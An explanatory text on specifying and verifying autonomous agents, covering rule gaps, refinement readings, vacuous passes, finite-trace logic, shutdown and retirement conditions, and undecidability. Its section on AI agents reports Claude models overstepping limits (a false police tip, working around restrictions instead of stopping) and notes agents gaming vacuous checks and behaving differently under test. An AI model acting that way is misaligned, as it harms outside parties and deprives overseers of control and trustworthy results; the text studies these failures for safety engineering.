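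A conflict can also appear in the middle of an agent's task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient's consent settings change during a walk, the new settings forbid tracking that the monitoring goal still requires, and the controller has no way to continue. Each set of settings might work if it had applied from the start, so engineers who check each set separately can miss the problem.

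### Two readings of an undefined case

Verifiers must decide what a gap in the specification means before they can prove anything about it. Z, a specification language based on set theory, describes each operation by its effect and its precondition, which is the condition under which the operation is defined. Derrick, North and Simons (2011) explain in *Building a refinement checker for Z* that Z has two interpretations, which differ over what happens when the precondition is false.

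Under the standard, non-blocking reading, anything may happen if an operation is invoked in a situation its specification does not cover. Under the blocking reading, the operation cannot happen in that situation.

For the inspection robot, take the operation "go to the alarm", whose precondition is that there is an alarm and the battery is not low. A supplier delivers a robot that sets off for alarms whether or not its battery is low. To decide whether the robot meets the specification, let A be the step that the specification describes and C the step that the robot takes, and write "pre A" and "pre C" for their preconditions. If both use the same description of the state, each reading requires two things:

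| Reading | The robot can act when the specification says it can | The robot's action has a permitted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking | pre A → pre C | (pre A ∧ C) → A |
| Blocking | pre A → pre C | C → A |

The supplier's robot meets the condition in the middle column because it responds to every alarm that the specification covers. When the battery is low, pre A is false, so the non-blocking condition in the last column is automatically true and the robot passes. Under the blocking reading it fails, because it took a step (C) that the specification does not allow (A). *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) states the general rule that a non-blocking proof allows the new version to act in more situations than the old one, while a blocking proof requires the situations to stay the same.

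The two readings can have the opposite effect on a proof about the specification itself. The owner may ask whether the specification guarantees that the robot never sets off for an alarm on a low battery. It does under the blocking reading, but not under the non-blocking reading, because the specification leaves that case open and the robot may then do anything.

Mixing the readings is therefore dangerous. One team could prove the owner's guarantee from the specification under the blocking reading, while the supplier could prove that its robot meets the specification under the non-blocking reading. Both proofs would be valid, but the robot could still run out of power on its way to room 4.

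*On a New Notion of Partial Refinement* (2013) offers a third option. A program may fail where the specification requires it to succeed, but only if it leaves the state unchanged. This suits a bank transfer, which a computer can cancel without trace, but works less well for a robot that stops halfway along a corridor, because it has already moved and used some of its charge.

Blocked operations can also cause a model checker to miss failures. Temporal logic describes infinite traces, so the checker may ignore a run that reaches a dead end, including one in which the robot fails to dock. Derrick and colleagues' tool for translating Z for a model checker adds an "else" branch that leaves the state unchanged when no operation can apply. A blocked robot is then modelled as standing still for ever, and the checker correctly reports a violation of the battery rule.

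This branch had a loophole at first. The tool used a special value for undefined inputs, and a run could accept such an input, break the model's basic consistency condition for one step, and then continue as if the input had been valid. A robot with the same fault might get no reading from its battery sensor, wait a moment, and then act on the missing reading. Derrick and colleagues closed the loophole by requiring the consistency condition to hold before and after every ordinary step.

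### Doing nothing

Stopping resolves every conflict in the robot's table, but it may not be a good answer to every empty response, because some safety properties have deadlines and a robot can miss a deadline by standing still. Stopping does satisfy every safety property that only forbids the robot from doing something. For example, a robot that never leaves its dock will never drive into anyone, enter a private office or block a fire exit.

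An idle robot fails its liveness properties, because any alarm that sounds goes without an inspection. Engineers who count only forbidden actions would nevertheless give it a perfect score. The usual protection is to require progress and safety together. Sogokon and colleagues describe a common form of this, the reach-avoid requirement:

◇[0,T] target ∧ □[0,T] safe

This requires the vehicle to reach its target within T units of time and to remain safe throughout, so a vehicle that stays parked away from the target does not satisfy it.

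Doing nothing can be dangerous for a moving vehicle, and it can mean different things. If the computer sends no new commands, the motors may hold their last speed, or cut out and let the vehicle coast. A car that holds its speed at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres for every second in which its program has no answer. If it instead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, and it may then be standing in a lane of fast traffic.

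Standing still is a safe default only if the machine can stop safely and its surroundings don't make the stopping place dangerous. A train can usually brake to a standstill and wait. Stopping is harder for aircraft. Sogokon and colleagues point out that a pilotless aircraft that falls on a populated area endangers people on the ground. A drone can avoid this by hovering, but only until its battery runs out, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover.

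A machine can do harm by staying still. If the care robot does nothing after the user falls, the user stays on the floor.

### Requirements that pass because nothing happens

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The alarm rule, □ (alarm → ◇ inspected), is therefore true of any model in which no alarm ever sounds, even if the robot in that model cannot move. Verifiers call this vacuous satisfaction. It can happen when an engineer forgets to connect the alarm to the rest of the model or accidentally rules out alarms with an environment assumption.

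*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives Beer and co-authors' definition, under which a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing the result. We can test for this by replacing "inspected" with "false", which gives □ (alarm → ◇ false). Since "false" is never true, this formula means that no alarm ever sounds. If the model passes it too, then passing the original rule is no evidence that alarms lead to inspections. *LASA* (2025), a paper on generating security properties for computer chips, cites a result that testing for vacuity takes at most roughly the time needed to check the formula, multiplied by the formula's length.

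Beer and co-authors reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Their figure is more than two decades old and comes from chips, so the rate for robots could be quite different.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same fault in software for AI agents. They examined 57 automated tasks from their own published collection, in which a separate program checks the agent's work before the task counts as finished. They found 47 checks that an agent could pass when the thing to be checked was missing. An agent could pass some of them by deleting the file. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled those on its list of real ones, so an invented case from a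 different series of law reports passed unchecked.

All 47 checks had already passed review. After the repairs, they caught all 209 damaged outputs in the test set, but the team had also used that set to guide the repairs. When the team kept the checks unchanged and damaged the outputs in new ways, 23.3% of the damaged outputs passed. Engineers who remove the vacuous passes they know about can therefore expect others to remain.

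A conflict between rules can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose one rule requires the robot to wait in the lobby during an evacuation, and another requires it to stay out. A program that looks for any behaviour consistent with both rules will still find one, because both rules are satisfied if no evacuation ever happens. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking rules of the "when … then … unless" kind, calls this a vacuous conflict. The tool finds it by checking whether each rule's trigger can ever occur without some rule being broken.

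### AI agents that do not stop

A program that follows a rule table has to halt, or at least signal an error, when no row matches its input. A language model, however, produces some output for almost any input, so an agent built on one fills gaps in its instructions with actions of its own. Nothing about such an action shows that the instructions didn't cover the case.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, during tests and internal work, in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effect on the outside world.

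In one case, Anthropic asked a model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and the model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions from the report. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model's behaviour was consistent with treating everything not forbidden as allowed. A person with the same list would almost certainly have known not to send the tip. Anthropic did not discover it until more than two months later, whereas a program that had halted would probably have been noticed the same day.

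Most of the other cases are closer to a conflict between the task and its restrictions. Anthropic uses the word "persistence" for these cases, in which a model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The restrictions ruled out every available way of completing the task, so the model should have stopped and reported this. Instead, the models acted as if the task took priority over the restriction, although nobody had given them that priority. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

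Tests may be a misleading guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The same pattern may not hold for Claude, and some of Anthropic's cases came from internal work, not tests. Still, the result suggests that what an agent does when it is stuck depends a good deal on what it thinks the task is for.

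Better instructions would have covered the police form, but they would not have been enough for the cases of persistence, where the model bypassed an existing restriction. Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring works, changed its training, and built software that blocked all the reported cases when tested on them.

### Finding and filling the gaps

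For agents that follow explicit rules, an engineer can search for gaps automatically. A solver, which is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can search for a situation outside every rule. For the robot's original three rules, the formula is

¬obstacle ∧ ¬lowBattery ∧ ¬(alarm ∧ ¬lowBattery)

and the solver finds one answer, in which all three conditions are false. It can often do this without going through the table row by row, so the method can work with far more conditions than anyone could list.

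Searching for conflicts takes more care, because comparing rules two at a time can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose the robot can go to its dock, to a spare charger in the lobby or to an empty room. When its battery is low, it must choose the dock or the lobby. In an evacuation, it must avoid the lobby, which leaves the dock or the room. If electricians are working on the dock, it must choose the lobby or the room. When all three conditions hold, any two of the rules leave one permitted place, but all three leave none. Calinescu and colleagues describe one tool that compares pairs of rules and another that analyses the whole set.

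Feng and colleagues used a tool that checks a whole rule set together, and found 62 problems in nine case studies with 233 rules in total. Ethicists and lawyers as well as engineers helped write the rules, which were for systems such as care robots and drones that detect tree disease. The problems include redundant rules and rules that were too strict or too weak, so not all of them are empty responses, but they show that careful people write faulty rules fairly often.

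A completeness check cannot find a gap that involves a condition missing from the specification's vocabulary. An "else" branch deals with some of these gaps by covering everything the other rules leave out. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) includes such branches in its plans for imaginary planetary rovers. Once a plan has an "else" branch, every completeness check passes, even if some gaps deserved their own rules, so engineers should run the check before adding the branch. The robot should also record each use of the branch to show which situations its designers failed to foresee.

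A single default is rarely right everywhere. "Wait here" is reasonable in an empty corridor, but not in a lift or in the doorway of a fire exit. The inspection robot might have the default "leave any doorway or lift, then wait", while a car needs something more like "slow down and pull over". These defaults are small plans that can also fail, so a verifier has to check them as carefully as the main rules.

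The robot can also ask a person. This works well when the missing answer depends on what somebody wants, as with the curtains, but the robot needs a rule for what to do if no reply comes. If the care robot's fall rule treats anything other than a "yes" as refusal, the robot will count an unconscious user as having refused help, and the rule will forbid a call for four minutes. The rule needs to distinguish "no" from silence, and to have the robot call after a short period of silence. An inspection robot that asks a caretaker at three in the morning may also get no reply, and it has to be somewhere safe while it waits.

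The strongest remedy is a proof that a safe action always remains. It isn't enough to show that the robot has a permitted action now, because that action could lead to a state with none. *LEGOS-SLEEC* counts a rule as conflicting if some possible situation that triggers it eventually leads to a conflict. The verifier looks for a set of safe states where every state has at least one action certain to keep the robot within the set. If the robot starts in the set, by induction it always has a safe action.

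Suppose each tile of travel uses one unit of the robot's battery charge. The set could then be all states in which the robot has at least as many units left as there are tiles between it and its dock. If the robot is 28 tiles away with 30 units left, it may go one tile further, which leaves it 29 tiles away with 29 units. Another step outwards would leave it 30 tiles away with 28 units, so that step is forbidden. A step towards the dock reduces both numbers by one and keeps the robot in the set, so that option is always available. A program called a shield can enforce the same limit while the robot runs.

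The proof assumes that the route to the dock stays open. If someone locks a door behind the robot, the distance to the dock could jump from 29 tiles to 60, too far for the robot to travel on its remaining charge. The specification needs to define where and how the robot should stop in that case.

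## How should a specification say when an agent's work ends?

Each of the owner's three requirements for the inspection robot starts with "always", which in ordinary temporal logic means forever. If somebody locks the robot away from its dock, it will have to stop somewhere, but the requirements don't specify where. They also don't cover what happens when its brakes wear out or the owner replaces it with a newer model.

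Suppose the owner puts the old robot on a shelf in the basement. Its battery runs flat, so it breaks the battery rule, and it breaks the alarm rule when it fails to inspect the next alarm. Read literally, the specification gives the owner no correct way to retire the robot while the building still has alarms.

Many formal models assume an agent that never finishes. In Gordon's model, agents choose an action, observe one another, move to the next state and repeat this indefinitely. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) note in *Gymnasium* that theorists of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, commonly assume it can go on acting without end. Work on language-model agents often assumes that the work ends. Dantas and colleagues, for example, define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it as a finite trace. That suits a single task, but the agent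 usually stays in service afterwards and keeps its passwords and permissions, so a specification needs separate rules for the end of a task and the end of an agent.

### Six kinds of ending

An end-of-life condition is a circumstance in which an agent must stop, hand over or retire, together with the state it must leave behind. For each one, somebody has to specify what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, what final state the agent must reach, and what happens to anything left over. For the inspection robot, the entries might be:

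| Ending | Trigger | Who decides | Final state | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | Inspection report received | The robot, by a fixed test | Ready for the next task | Temporary access to the room |
| Task impossible | No route found for 30 minutes | The robot, with a caretaker to confirm | Parked clear of doors | An uninspected alarm |
| Time or charge used up | End of shift, or only enough charge to reach the dock | The robot | Docked | A half-finished round |
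| Robot degraded | Braking distance above a set limit | A separate monitor | Stationary, brakes on | A heavy obstacle, and recent reports that may be wrong |
| Stop ordered | Button or message from an authorised person | That person | Stationary within two seconds | Open alarms, perhaps a blocked corridor |
| Retirement | Replacement, or the end of repairs and updates | The owner | Powered down, battery removed | Accounts, floor plans, camera footage, a lithium battery |

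The robot shouldn't be the only judge of its own degradation, because a fault in its sensors may also hide the fault. An adaptive agent has a further problem, since the rules it would use to judge itself may be the ones that have drifted. (Switching to a simpler controller can keep a degraded robot moving for a while, but the specification still has to say when that should end.)

An order to stop raises the opposite difficulty. The robot can detect the order perfectly well, but its other rules give it reasons to carry on. With an alarm unanswered, stopping breaks the alarm rule, and a planner that weighs the two might finish the inspection first. The stop rule therefore needs priority. It could read

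□ (stopOrder → ◇[0,2] (stopped W released))

where times are in seconds and "p W q" is the weaker "until": p holds until q does, or for ever if q never comes. The robot must stop within two seconds and stay stopped until somebody releases it. The emergency-brake rule for European trains needs the same operator, in case the driver has fainted.

The open alarms still need an owner. One way to allow for them is to change the alarm rule to

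□ (alarm → ◇ (inspected ∨ handedOver))

where ∨ stands for "or". This creates a loophole, since the robot could satisfy the rule by handing over every alarm and never leaving its dock. The engineer can close it by permitting a handover only during one of the last five endings. "Handed over" also has to mean that a person or another robot has accepted the alarm. A message to a caretaker who left in March shouldn't count.

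### When is a task impossible?

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. In a finite model, a program can find all the dead ends by working backwards. It marks the goal states, then marks every state with a transition into a marked state, repeating this second step until there are no new states to mark. Any state still unmarked is a dead end.

In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali use this idea to turn the rules for a business process into a program that carries out the process. They delete every state from which no permitted ending is reachable, so each step the program offers still leaves a way to finish properly. They also have to assume that the process doesn't loop forever, because it could do so without ever ending, even if a permitted ending is always reachable.

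Whether a goal is impossible depends on what the model contains. If the robot has 10 units of charge and an alarm is 12 tiles away, it can reach the alarm only if the model includes charging. "Impossible" therefore has to mean impossible by a certain time with certain resources. In an open environment, it also has to mean impossible as far as the robot knows, because a locked door and a bricked-up door look the same on its map until somebody opens the locked one. The 30-minute trigger in the table is a compromise. With a shorter wait, the robot would give up on alarms it could have reached, while a longer wait would leave the caretaker unaware of an alarm that nobody is going to inspect.

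A robot can also cause dead ends itself, for example by driving down a step that it can't drive back up. A rule that only requires it to report impossible tasks would let it drive down and then report. The engineer can prevent this by requiring that an authorised ending always be reachable. In computation tree logic, this is written AG EF properEnd, where EF means "eventually, along at least one path".

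### Temporal logic for traces that end

De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* keeps the usual formulas but evaluates them on a trace with a last state. "Always p" then means that p holds in every state up to and including the last, and "eventually p" means that p holds in at least one of those states.

The last state has no next state, so a specification must settle whether a "next" formula is true or false there. *LeanLTL* (2025) describes the two options. Strong next, Xˢp, is false in the last state because it requires a next state to exist, while weak next, Xʷp, is true there because it requires p to hold only if there is a next state.

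The choice matters for a rule as simple as "once retired, the robot stays retired":

□ (retired → X retired)

With a strong next, every state in which the robot is retired must be followed by another such state. The last state of a finite trace has no successor, so the rule holds only on finite traces in which the robot never retires. With a weak next, the rule means what its author intended. But a weak next is wrong for the bumper rule, □ (bumperPressed → X stopped), if the log ends at the moment of impact, because the robot would pass without having stopped. With a strong next it would fail, which seems the better verdict for a safety investigation.

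Nested operators can change their meaning entirely. On an infinite trace, □◇docked ("always eventually docked") requires the robot to keep coming back to its dock. Take the finite trace

dock, hall, dock, hall

and check ◇docked in each state. It is true in the first three, since the robot is at the dock in the third. In the fourth, the robot is in the hall and no later state exists, so ◇docked is false and the whole formula fails. Drop the last state and the formula passes. A robot that spent the whole day in the hall and docked only in the final state would pass as well.

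On a finite trace, "always eventually docked" means "docked at the last step". De Giacomo and Vardi show that "eventually always docked" reduces to the same thing. On infinite traces the two differ, since a robot that alternates forever between dock and hall satisfies the first but not the second. On finite traces, an owner who wants regular visits to the dock has to specify them another way, for example by forbidding more than three consecutive steps away from it. The alarm rule, □ (alarm → ◇ inspected), still requires an inspection after every alarm, but the inspection must now come before the trace ends.

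Some requirements that an endless run can meet become contradictory when the run has to end. An example from De Giacomo and colleagues can be applied to a robot that moves between a dock and a lobby. The robot must visit the dock at least once, every visit to the dock must be followed at some point by a visit to the lobby, every visit to the lobby must be followed at some point by a visit to the dock, and the robot can't be in both places at once. An endless patrol can meet these requirements, but a finite one can't, because whichever place the robot visits last requires a later visit to the other.

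Most tools were built for infinite traces, so engineers often extend a finite run artificially. One way is to repeat the last state forever, a convention of Alpern and Schneider's that Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* describes as common in planning. Another is to add a marker, "end", which becomes true after the last real state and stays true while every other statement becomes false. With this marker, a rule such as □ brakesWorking fails for every robot, because brakesWorking is false once the run is over.

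De Giacomo and colleagues used a model checker to test 18 standard rule patterns for business processes, and found that the marker preserves the meaning of 17. The exception was meant to prohibit task B immediately after task A. Because its formula used a strong next, it also prohibited A from being the last task, which none of the published descriptions mentioned. If a robot had a rule of this form to prevent it from switching on its motors immediately after removing the battery, the rule would also prohibit removing the battery as its last action.

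Finite traces also make it simple to test whether an agent may stop on its own. It may stop if the trace so far satisfies every rule. If an alarm is outstanding, the robot has to continue or hand the alarm over. The test should apply only to voluntary endings, since a person who presses the stop button shouldn't have to wait for the agent to pass it.

### Why a monitor may never reach a verdict

A robot that is still running has produced the beginning of a longer trace, not a complete finite one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that a monitor should distinguish the two, because the behaviour continues after the observation stops. For the trace dock, hall, dock, hall, "always eventually docked" is false if the robot has finished and undecided if it is still running.

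A finite record of the run can neither refute the alarm rule, since an inspection could still follow, nor confirm it, since the robot might never answer a later alarm. A monitor with three verdicts ("true", "false" and "unknown") would therefore show "unknown" throughout the run, and Amjad and colleagues conclude that such a monitor is useless for this property.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart accept the logic but consider it impractical to leave such properties unmonitored, since engineers meet them often. They split "unknown" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", much like the "currently true" and "currently false" of the monitoring tool that Luckcuck and colleagues describe. If an alarm sounds at 10:00 and the robot inspects it at 10:20, the monitor shows "possibly false" for those 20 minutes. A caretaker can then see which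 alarms are outstanding, but not whether the robot is on its way or has fallen over in the stairwell.

A deadline does help with that. If the rule says

□ (alarm → ◇[0,10] inspected)

with times in minutes, the monitor can return a final "false" at 10:10. As with the battery rule, the deadline brings the requirement close to a safety property, an effect that Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, accounted for formally. The monitor still can't return a final "true" while the robot is in service, because the robot might miss the next alarm.

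A deadline may also be closer than "eventually" to what the owner meant. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) note that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some limit" without knowing the limit. They added an operator with this meaning, "prompt eventually", to temporal logic. The operator is useful in a proof, where showing that some limit exists may be enough, but a monitor needs the actual limit.

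Once the robot has retired for good, every remaining "possibly false" verdict becomes "false" and every "possibly true" becomes "true". Silence isn't enough for the monitor to establish that the run is over, because a robot that has crashed or lost its network connection also sends nothing. So the specification should require a signed-off final message, and a monitor outside the robot should raise an alert if messages stop without one.

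### Time limits in reinforcement learning

Programs that train agents can make a similar mistake, by treating the end of observation as the end of the agent's life. Suppose a robot learns to patrol by earning 1 point for every step it takes safely. The training program discounts later rewards, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. From a state in which the robot can continue for ever, the total is

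1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The program estimates the sum of this series. After each step, it adjusts its estimate for the old state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus 0.99 times its estimate for the new state. Here the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the robot has fallen downstairs and the run is really over, no more rewards can follow, so the target is only the last reward, 1.

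Suppose the simulator stops every run after 1,000 steps to start the robot somewhere else. A program that records this as a real ending scores the last step as 1, although the robot was in no trouble. If the robot had passed through the same state at step 500, the score would have been about 100. Unless the robot's input includes the time, the program can't tell the two visits apart and learns some average of the two scores.

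In Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways a run can end. "Termination" means the agent reached a state that ends the run, and "truncation" means time ran out. Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the update rule so that a timeout no longer sets future rewards to zero. They trained a simulated one-legged robot in runs of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Another remedy is to let runs continue past their nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the reward still missing after n extra steps. In this example the bound is 100 × 0.99ⁿ, so 459 extra steps are enough to reduce the error to at most 1 point.

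The mistake also affects how engineers judge a robot after training. If an attempt to pick something up times out, they may assume it would never have succeeded. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls this truncation bias and notes that it makes the policy look worse than it is.

When a task has a real time limit, the agent should know about it, but it may then behave badly near the end. Pardo and colleagues describe a task in which jumping into a trap earns 1 point and every later step in the trap loses 1. An agent that knows the remaining time learns to jump at the last moment, which earns the point and avoids the penalties. Their hopping robot, when told its remaining time, learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. Towers and colleagues similarly note that a racing car has no reason to avoid crashing just after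 the finishing line if the run ends there.

An inspection robot leased until midnight could get the maximum score by using the last of its battery to respond to one more alarm, even if it then stopped in the doorway of a fire exit. Its training would penalize this only if the engineers had also scored the final state.

An agent without a clock can also fail to recognise when a goal is out of reach. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tests, an agent on a grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 points or another worth 20, and it lost 1 point for each move. The agent without a clock valued a square two moves from the larger goal at about 31 points, even with one step left, when it could no longer reach the goal and would only lose a point by moving. It always moved towards the nearest goal. The agent with a clock stayed where it was when it had too little time to reach a goal.

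Orders to stop need similar care in training. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. An agent can learn from a stop that its behaviour was unacceptable, but not what it should have done. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues' method also kept the agent close to its earlier behaviour, which contained some knowledge of the task, and the spacecraft landed.

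The scoring can also go wrong by encouraging the agent to seek a stop. If the agent loses a point for every step of a tedious job, continuing forever is worth −100, while a stop that loses 1 point and counts as a real ending is worth −1. The agent would then learn to provoke the supervisor into stopping it.

### What engineering standards require

SAE International's driving automation standard, J3016, defines a safe final state called a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or leave the traffic first. The definition specifies the type of final state but not how low the risk must be, and "should not continue" lets the manufacturer decide when a trip should end.

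An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why these details matter. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but in this case the taxi should have stayed where it was.

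Spacecraft rules are more exact about what an agent leaves behind. The US government's practices on orbital debris, updated in 2019, ask operators to drain fuel and batteries so that they can't explode, and to remove a satellite from low orbit within 25 years of the end of its mission. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission shortened the limit to five years for the satellites it licenses. The US practices also set a success rate of at least 90% for disposal, so an operator with 1,000 satellites could leave 100 dead ones in orbit and still meet it.

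The trigger is harder to specify, because operators have a reason to keep using a satellite that still works. The European Space Agency designed its Envisat satellite to last five years but used it for ten, until contact failed suddenly in April 2012. It is still in orbit, and nobody can send it a command. Any agent that has to take part in its own disposal carries the same risk, so the trigger must come while the agent can still carry out the steps.

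Recent guidance on retiring software agents concentrates on data and access. The UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, requires organisations that decommission a model or system to delete the relevant data and configuration details securely. The European standards body ETSI has since based its standard EN 304 223 on that code. The security organisation OWASP ranked "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks from accounts that belong to programs instead of people, because keys and accounts often remain after the program that used them is retired.

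These measures deal with much of the last column of the table, but not with unfinished work. An agent that books travel might leave behind a half-confirmed hotel reservation and a scheduled job that starts a new copy of the agent every morning. Deleting its memory could make things worse, because nobody would then know about the reservation. Unfinished work has to be handed over first, then scheduled jobs and permissions removed, and data deleted last.

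It can also be unclear what has been retired. When a company withdraws a language model, an agent that another company built on it may lose the model or continue on a successor that behaves differently, even though the agent's owner made no decision. The withdrawn model may also still exist. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

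The EU's AI Act is vague about the final state. Under its article on human oversight, people should be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". For the travel agent, that could mean cancelling the half-confirmed reservation, completing it or leaving it alone, and the right choice may depend on whether the traveller is already on the plane.

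Degradation has the vaguest trigger, because an agent that learns may become slightly worse every week without a noticeable failure. The robot's owner could require its retirement or repair if, in any month, it reaches fewer than 95% of alarms within ten minutes. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a monitor can check it.

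## Which questions about such agents can no verifier settle?

No program can read any robot's software and always report correctly whether the robot will obey a precise rule, such as the inspection robot's collision rule. This question is undecidable even when the rule is a single line of temporal logic. Verifying agents is also difficult in practice because the number of agents may change during a run, and each added agent multiplies the number of combined states.

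### Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop, which is called the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer it for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

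Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly everything a program does. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. If a silent program, which runs forever and outputs nothing, lacks the behaviour in question, the proof uses another program, Q, that has it. To find out whether some program P ever stops, one can write a new program that first runs P with its output hidden and then acts like Q. The new program behaves like Q if P stops and like the silent program if P runs forever, so determining whether it has the behaviour would also determine whether P stops. If the silent program has the behaviour, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

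The theorem applies only to behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that questions about a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, are decidable. An engineer can therefore ban a dangerous instruction from a robot's code and check for it automatically, but the check will also reject programs that contain the instruction but never execute it.

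### A version for robots

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input and compute a result. A robot's control program instead keeps reading its sensors and must finish each response quickly. In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a similar theorem for such programs.

Their model robot repeats one cycle forever. In each cycle it reads its input signals, runs at most a fixed number of instructions and sends its output signals. A run produces an endless trace of these inputs and outputs. The theorem holds under what they call "mild conditions":

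- There is an idle robot, which does nothing visible but can still compute internally.
- Engineers can combine the idle robot with any other, so that the result idles until some internal event and then starts work, or works until the event and then idles.
- The robot can carry out any computation in the background, or have a cloud service do it.
- A run that violates the property still violates it if the robot idles for a while first. If a run of pure idling violates the property, it still does so after any finite period of activity.

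The proof again uses an arbitrary program P. An idle robot obeys the collision rule, provided nobody walks into it, so the proof for that rule uses a robot that idles while running a few instructions of P in each cycle, and starts driving recklessly if P ever stops. This robot obeys the collision rule exactly when P never stops. An idle robot breaks the alarm rule, so the proof for that rule uses a robot that answers every alarm while running P, and idles forever once P stops. This robot obeys the alarm rule exactly when P never stops.

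The last condition excludes some ordinary requirements, such as "visit room 4 at least once", because idling forever violates that requirement but idling after a visit does not. Such requirements are not necessarily easier to decide, because a robot that idles until P stops and then visits room 4 meets the requirement exactly when P stops.

A verifier could test the robot as well as read its code. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a verifier that has the robot's whole program, chooses what the robot senses in each round, and gives a verdict after finitely many rounds. They show that a robot can defeat any such verifier by misbehaving after a "yes" and behaving well after a "no". The robot doesn't need to be capable of every possible computation, but it must be able to see the verdict, which an engineer could hide. The result also assumes that a verifier that answers "no" after one test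 would have answered "no" after any other test of the same robot, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen admit is quite a strong assumption.

They also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are programs that block a robot's unethical actions while it runs. That seems too strong, because a governor doesn't have to predict everything the robot will ever do if it can recognise a forbidden action in time to block it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, notes that a runtime monitor changes a program's execution instead of classifying the program.

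### What engineers can still prove

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. An engineer may still be able to prove that one particular robot always keeps more than its braking distance from obstacles. A general method is also possible if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe.

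Any checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones, including one about as long as the checker itself. This program follows the rule "if this checker approves me, do the forbidden thing; otherwise do nothing". Approval would make the program unsafe, so the checker cannot approve it. The program therefore does nothing and is safe.

Programs like this are probably rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. When Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of them performed a forbidden action, usually within the first six steps. Running each program for 128 steps caught every one. Robot software isn't random, so the percentages don't carry over, but the result suggests that an adversary is a bigger threat to verification than chance is.

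A program that looks harmless can be very hard to verify. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. Better provers, human or AI, can settle more such cases, but no prover can settle all of them.

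The owner can help by choosing requirements that a finite record can confirm. "Send a signed self-test report before moving" is one, because once the robot has sent the report, nothing it does later can violate the requirement. A finite record can't confirm "never collide", because the robot could still collide after the record ends.

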